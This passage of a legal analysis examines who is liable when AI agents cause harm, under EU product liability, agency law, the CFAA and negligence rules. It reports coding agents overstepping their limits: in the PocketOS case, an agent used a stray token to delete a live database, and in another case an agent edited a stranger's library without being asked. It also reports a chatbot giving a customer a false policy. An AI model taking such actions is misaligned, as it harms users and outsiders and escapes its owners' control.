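The EU's product liability directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older versions stay under the previous rules, though a substantial update may count as a new product. Companies can't use their terms to exclude this liability, so a $100 liability cap wouldn't block a claim.

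The directive does cover the destruction or corruption of data, but with limits that rule out most of the incidents in the news:

- Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses its database can't.
- The data must not be used for professional purposes.
- If the owner can restore the data at no cost, for example from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

The directive protects people like the user in Event A, who loses personal documents with no backup. The user would still have to put a monetary value on them, and compensation for distress depends on national law. Dana's photographs were for clients, so the directive wouldn't cover them, even though the same flaw in the harness could have deleted either set of files.

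### The law of agency and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the law of agency, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, who is usually bound by what the agent does within their authority. An AI system isn't a legal person, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that the deployer is bound by what the AI does within the scope the deployer configured, and that in the United States this scope depends heavily on the facts.

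In the best-known case, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the tribunal's rejection of the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

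*Moffatt* is good evidence that a company can't blame its software, but it is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned false information given to a customer, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover an agent that edits a stranger's code.

The company selling the AI can also be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as the agent of the employers using it. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

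Employment law offers a closer comparison for coding agents. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, often even if the employee broke instructions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant pay all the damages. If courts treated AI agents like employees, a company couldn't reduce its share by blaming the agent's "autonomy". No court appears to have treated a coding agent this way.

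### Unauthorised access and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. The user's own browser contacts Amazon throughout. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome, sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

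The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI tool.

The judges kept the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and reports that they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. Ropes & Gray warns that the result could differ if a company's own servers contacted the website directly.

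Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the same unwanted edit by a coding agent such as Claude Code might count as access by the user if the agent ran on their laptop, but as access by Anthropic if it ran on the web, where Anthropic manages the machines.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

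A company can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA against hiQ, which collected data from public profiles, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn.

EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the Perplexity case, welcomed the ruling because users operate the tool. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, since Amazon can still enforce its terms against them. This concern is serious because, if the user is the one who accesses the website, Amazon could sue a person who never saw the agent break a rule.

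### PocketOS under each route

No court appears to have ruled on the PocketOS deletion. The lawyers Crane contacted would probably have started with the contracts. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* treats the companies that supply its AI models as outside providers, so a business customer's agreement is with Cursor, not Anthropic.

If the terms that applied in April resembled the current ones, Cursor could argue that PocketOS had accepted the risk of data loss by letting the agent run commands automatically. PocketOS could reply that Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. A claim against Railway would depend on the companies' dispute about the token. Railway's admission that the choice of tokens wasn't obvious would help PocketOS.

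If the contracts allowed a negligence claim, the result would depend on the state's rules for dividing fault, which Nguyen and colleagues describe. Suppose PocketOS lost $100,000 and a jury assigned 40% of the fault to PocketOS, 25% each to Cursor and Railway, and 10% to Anthropic. These figures are invented.

| Rule on fault | What PocketOS could recover |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays its own share | $25,000 each from Cursor and Railway, $10,000 from Anthropic |
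| Joint and several liability | $60,000 in total, from any one of the three |
| Victim gets nothing at 50% fault or more | $60,000, but nothing if the jury raised PocketOS's share to 50% |
| Victim gets nothing if at all at fault | Nothing |

PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it, so the company would struggle to avoid some of the blame. In a state with the strictest rule, being even 1% at fault would end its case. Its losses were also purely financial, and they shrank once Railway recovered the data.

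PocketOS's other legal options are weaker. The EU directive doesn't compensate companies, and American product liability law for software is unsettled. A hacking claim would be a poor fit for the facts, because PocketOS's own agent used PocketOS's valid token.

The car-rental firms are in a different position because their contracts were with PocketOS. If they sued and the court followed *Moffatt*, PocketOS couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent. It might then have to compensate its customers and be unable to recover the money from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. After Railway restored the data, Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable announcement.

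### Event C: a volunteer with no contract

Without a contract, the volunteer benefits because nobody's liability limits apply. But the volunteer also has no contract terms to enforce and must rely on the general law.

The company is the most promising defendant. Its employee let an agent use an account that could edit the library, and employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The volunteer has a good argument that the company should have taken more care, because a company that lets an agent change shared code can easily foresee that a bad edit would waste the maintainer's time.

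Proving a loss would be harder. Git can bring back the old version, and the volunteer earns nothing from the library. The main loss is perhaps two weekends spent finding the edit, checking the release and answering puzzled users. Courts don't readily compensate people for unpaid time, and a lawyer would cost more than any likely award.

American law also recognises "trespass to chattels", which means interfering with someone's belongings, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected such a claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails hadn't damaged the computers or stopped them working properly. An unwanted edit changes the software itself, so the volunteer's case is somewhat stronger. But the volunteer would have to persuade a court that a reversible edit did real damage, and that the company interfered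 intentionally even though nobody there asked for the edit.

Hacking law probably wouldn't help, because the employee's account had permission to edit the library. As Ropes & Gray explain, the US Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren* (2021) that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The outcome could be different if the agent had found and used a stolen password. But the law punishes intentional access, and courts haven't decided whether a company intends a break-in that only its agent chose to attempt.

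As a private individual, the volunteer can at least bring a claim under the EU directive. A court would have to decide whether a library that businesses rely on is used "for professional purposes" when its owner maintains it as a hobby. Even if the volunteer won that point, restoring the code from Git for free might leave no loss to compensate.

The volunteer has several reasonable arguments but little to gain from making them. The company should offer to repair the library and pay for the volunteer's time without waiting for a lawsuit, because it deployed the agent and the volunteer got nothing from it.

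The volunteer faces little risk of being sued by people who installed the altered release. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and the EU directive exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the faulty library into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

### Unwanted changes that arrive as proposals

Most outsiders and their agents can't edit a library directly. They send a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only if the maintainer accepts it. In the AI Security Institute's test incident, a maintainer rejected the agent's code, so it wasn't added to the library.

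Maintainers accept some kinds of automation. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which 26% of 351 popular GitHub projects used bots, and another in which projects accepted 65% of the security updates proposed by Dependabot, a bot that replaces outdated components. Dependabot's proposals are narrow and predictable, but a general-purpose agent can produce a long, plausible change whose faults take an hour to find. It can also send similar changes to fifty projects in an afternoon.

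The law gives maintainers almost no compensation for that hour. In practice, they can protect themselves by closing the proposal, blocking the account or refusing all changes from agents. The account holder should have to answer questions about what their agent sent, because otherwise the maintainer does the checking that the product's terms assign to the user.

If a maintainer accepts a harmful change, some responsibility moves to them in an everyday sense, since they had the last chance to stop it. But it would be unfair to treat an unpaid reviewer as the main cause, because the person who sent the change chose to use the agent and could have tested the result before asking a stranger to read it.

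### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the deployer decides what the agent can access and gains from its work. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a strong reason to remove stray access tokens and keep backups. Holding the deployer responsible is also simplest for outsiders, who may be able to identify the company whose account changed their software but not the model behind it.

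A deployer can't inspect a model's training, and its contract may leave it with costs that only the developer could have prevented. Farrag and Saber use the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. A user who approves a command that looks harmless can be blamed in this way.

Supporters of developer liability stress that developers can fix the cause. One change to a harness can protect every customer, whereas thousands of customers would each have to discover the danger themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers liable for defective designs, or to make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense, to give them a financial reason to build safer products. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design stops the user from seeing what subagents are doing, the developer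 shouldn't be able to blame the user for failing to step in.

Developers don't choose where customers use their agents. Anthropic, for example, couldn't know that a PocketOS project file contained a token that gave control over the live database. Making developers pay for every loss that results from such access would raise prices for careful customers and give careless ones less reason to improve.

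A third approach divides the cost according to how much control each party had. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) observes that existing law generally works when either the user has firm control over the output or the developer can clearly foresee the harm. Both conditions are less likely to hold with agents. Colorado's 2026 AI law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination claims about automated decisions.

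Sharing fault seems fairest in principle, but juries may divide it badly. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in short cases involving generative AI. Of the 190 whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 36% initially assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

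When participants reassigned the AI's share of the blame, they gave some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 relevant answers, rather than all of it to the company that provided the system. One participant had started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the provider, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. After removing the AI, this person lowered the provider's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

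The figure of 71 overstates the problem, because everyone else's share has to rise somewhat when one party drops out. After allowing for a proportional rise, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, so they might do better than people reading a paragraph online. But even a small shift can be expensive for victims in states where they get nothing once their share of fault passes a certain level.

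Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would help outsiders like the volunteer, who could collect full damages from the company that ran the agent. The company could then try to recover part of the money from the product maker or the model developer. The company has contracts, logs and lawyers, so it is much better placed than the volunteer to argue about who was at fault for the edit.

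Customers who chose the agent themselves are harder to protect this way without rewarding carelessness. For them, it makes more sense to divide the loss according to how much control each party had, provided the contract terms don't waive the developer's share in advance.

### How the log affects a claim

Whoever brings a claim usually has to prove it, but the other side may hold the useful evidence. In Event C, the volunteer can see in Git what changed and which account changed it. To prove carelessness, the volunteer also needs to know whether the employee had told the agent to leave the library alone, whether the harness asked for approval, and whether anyone read the edit before it went out. Those facts are in the company's trace, not in Git.

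Once a lawsuit has begun, American courts can order the company and the model developer to hand over their copies of the trace. They can also penalise a party for losing electronic evidence it should have kept for an expected lawsuit. But a developer that deletes a session after 30 days under its normal policy, before anyone has complained, has usually done nothing wrong. An early letter asking the company and the developer to preserve their records can therefore help the volunteer more than a detailed complaint three months later.

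The EU directive gives victims more help by letting a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a product maker that never recorded its agent's commands may have nothing to disclose. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in some negligence claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

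Users can also struggle to prove that they were careful. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the four coding agents' documentation to suggest that any record shows whether the user did the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change. A user who studied an edit for an hour might leave the same evidence as one who clicked "approve" at once.

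In the PocketOS case, Railway's log proves that a valid token deleted the disk. To blame Cursor, PocketOS would also need a trace showing that a guardrail didn't work as advertised. Otherwise, Cursor could say that PocketOS had switched the guardrail off. To blame Anthropic, PocketOS would have to show a fault in the model, and one trace can't show whether the agent's guess was rare or common behaviour. Anthropic could look for the same behaviour in other customers' sessions, but it has little reason to volunteer the results to anyone suing it.
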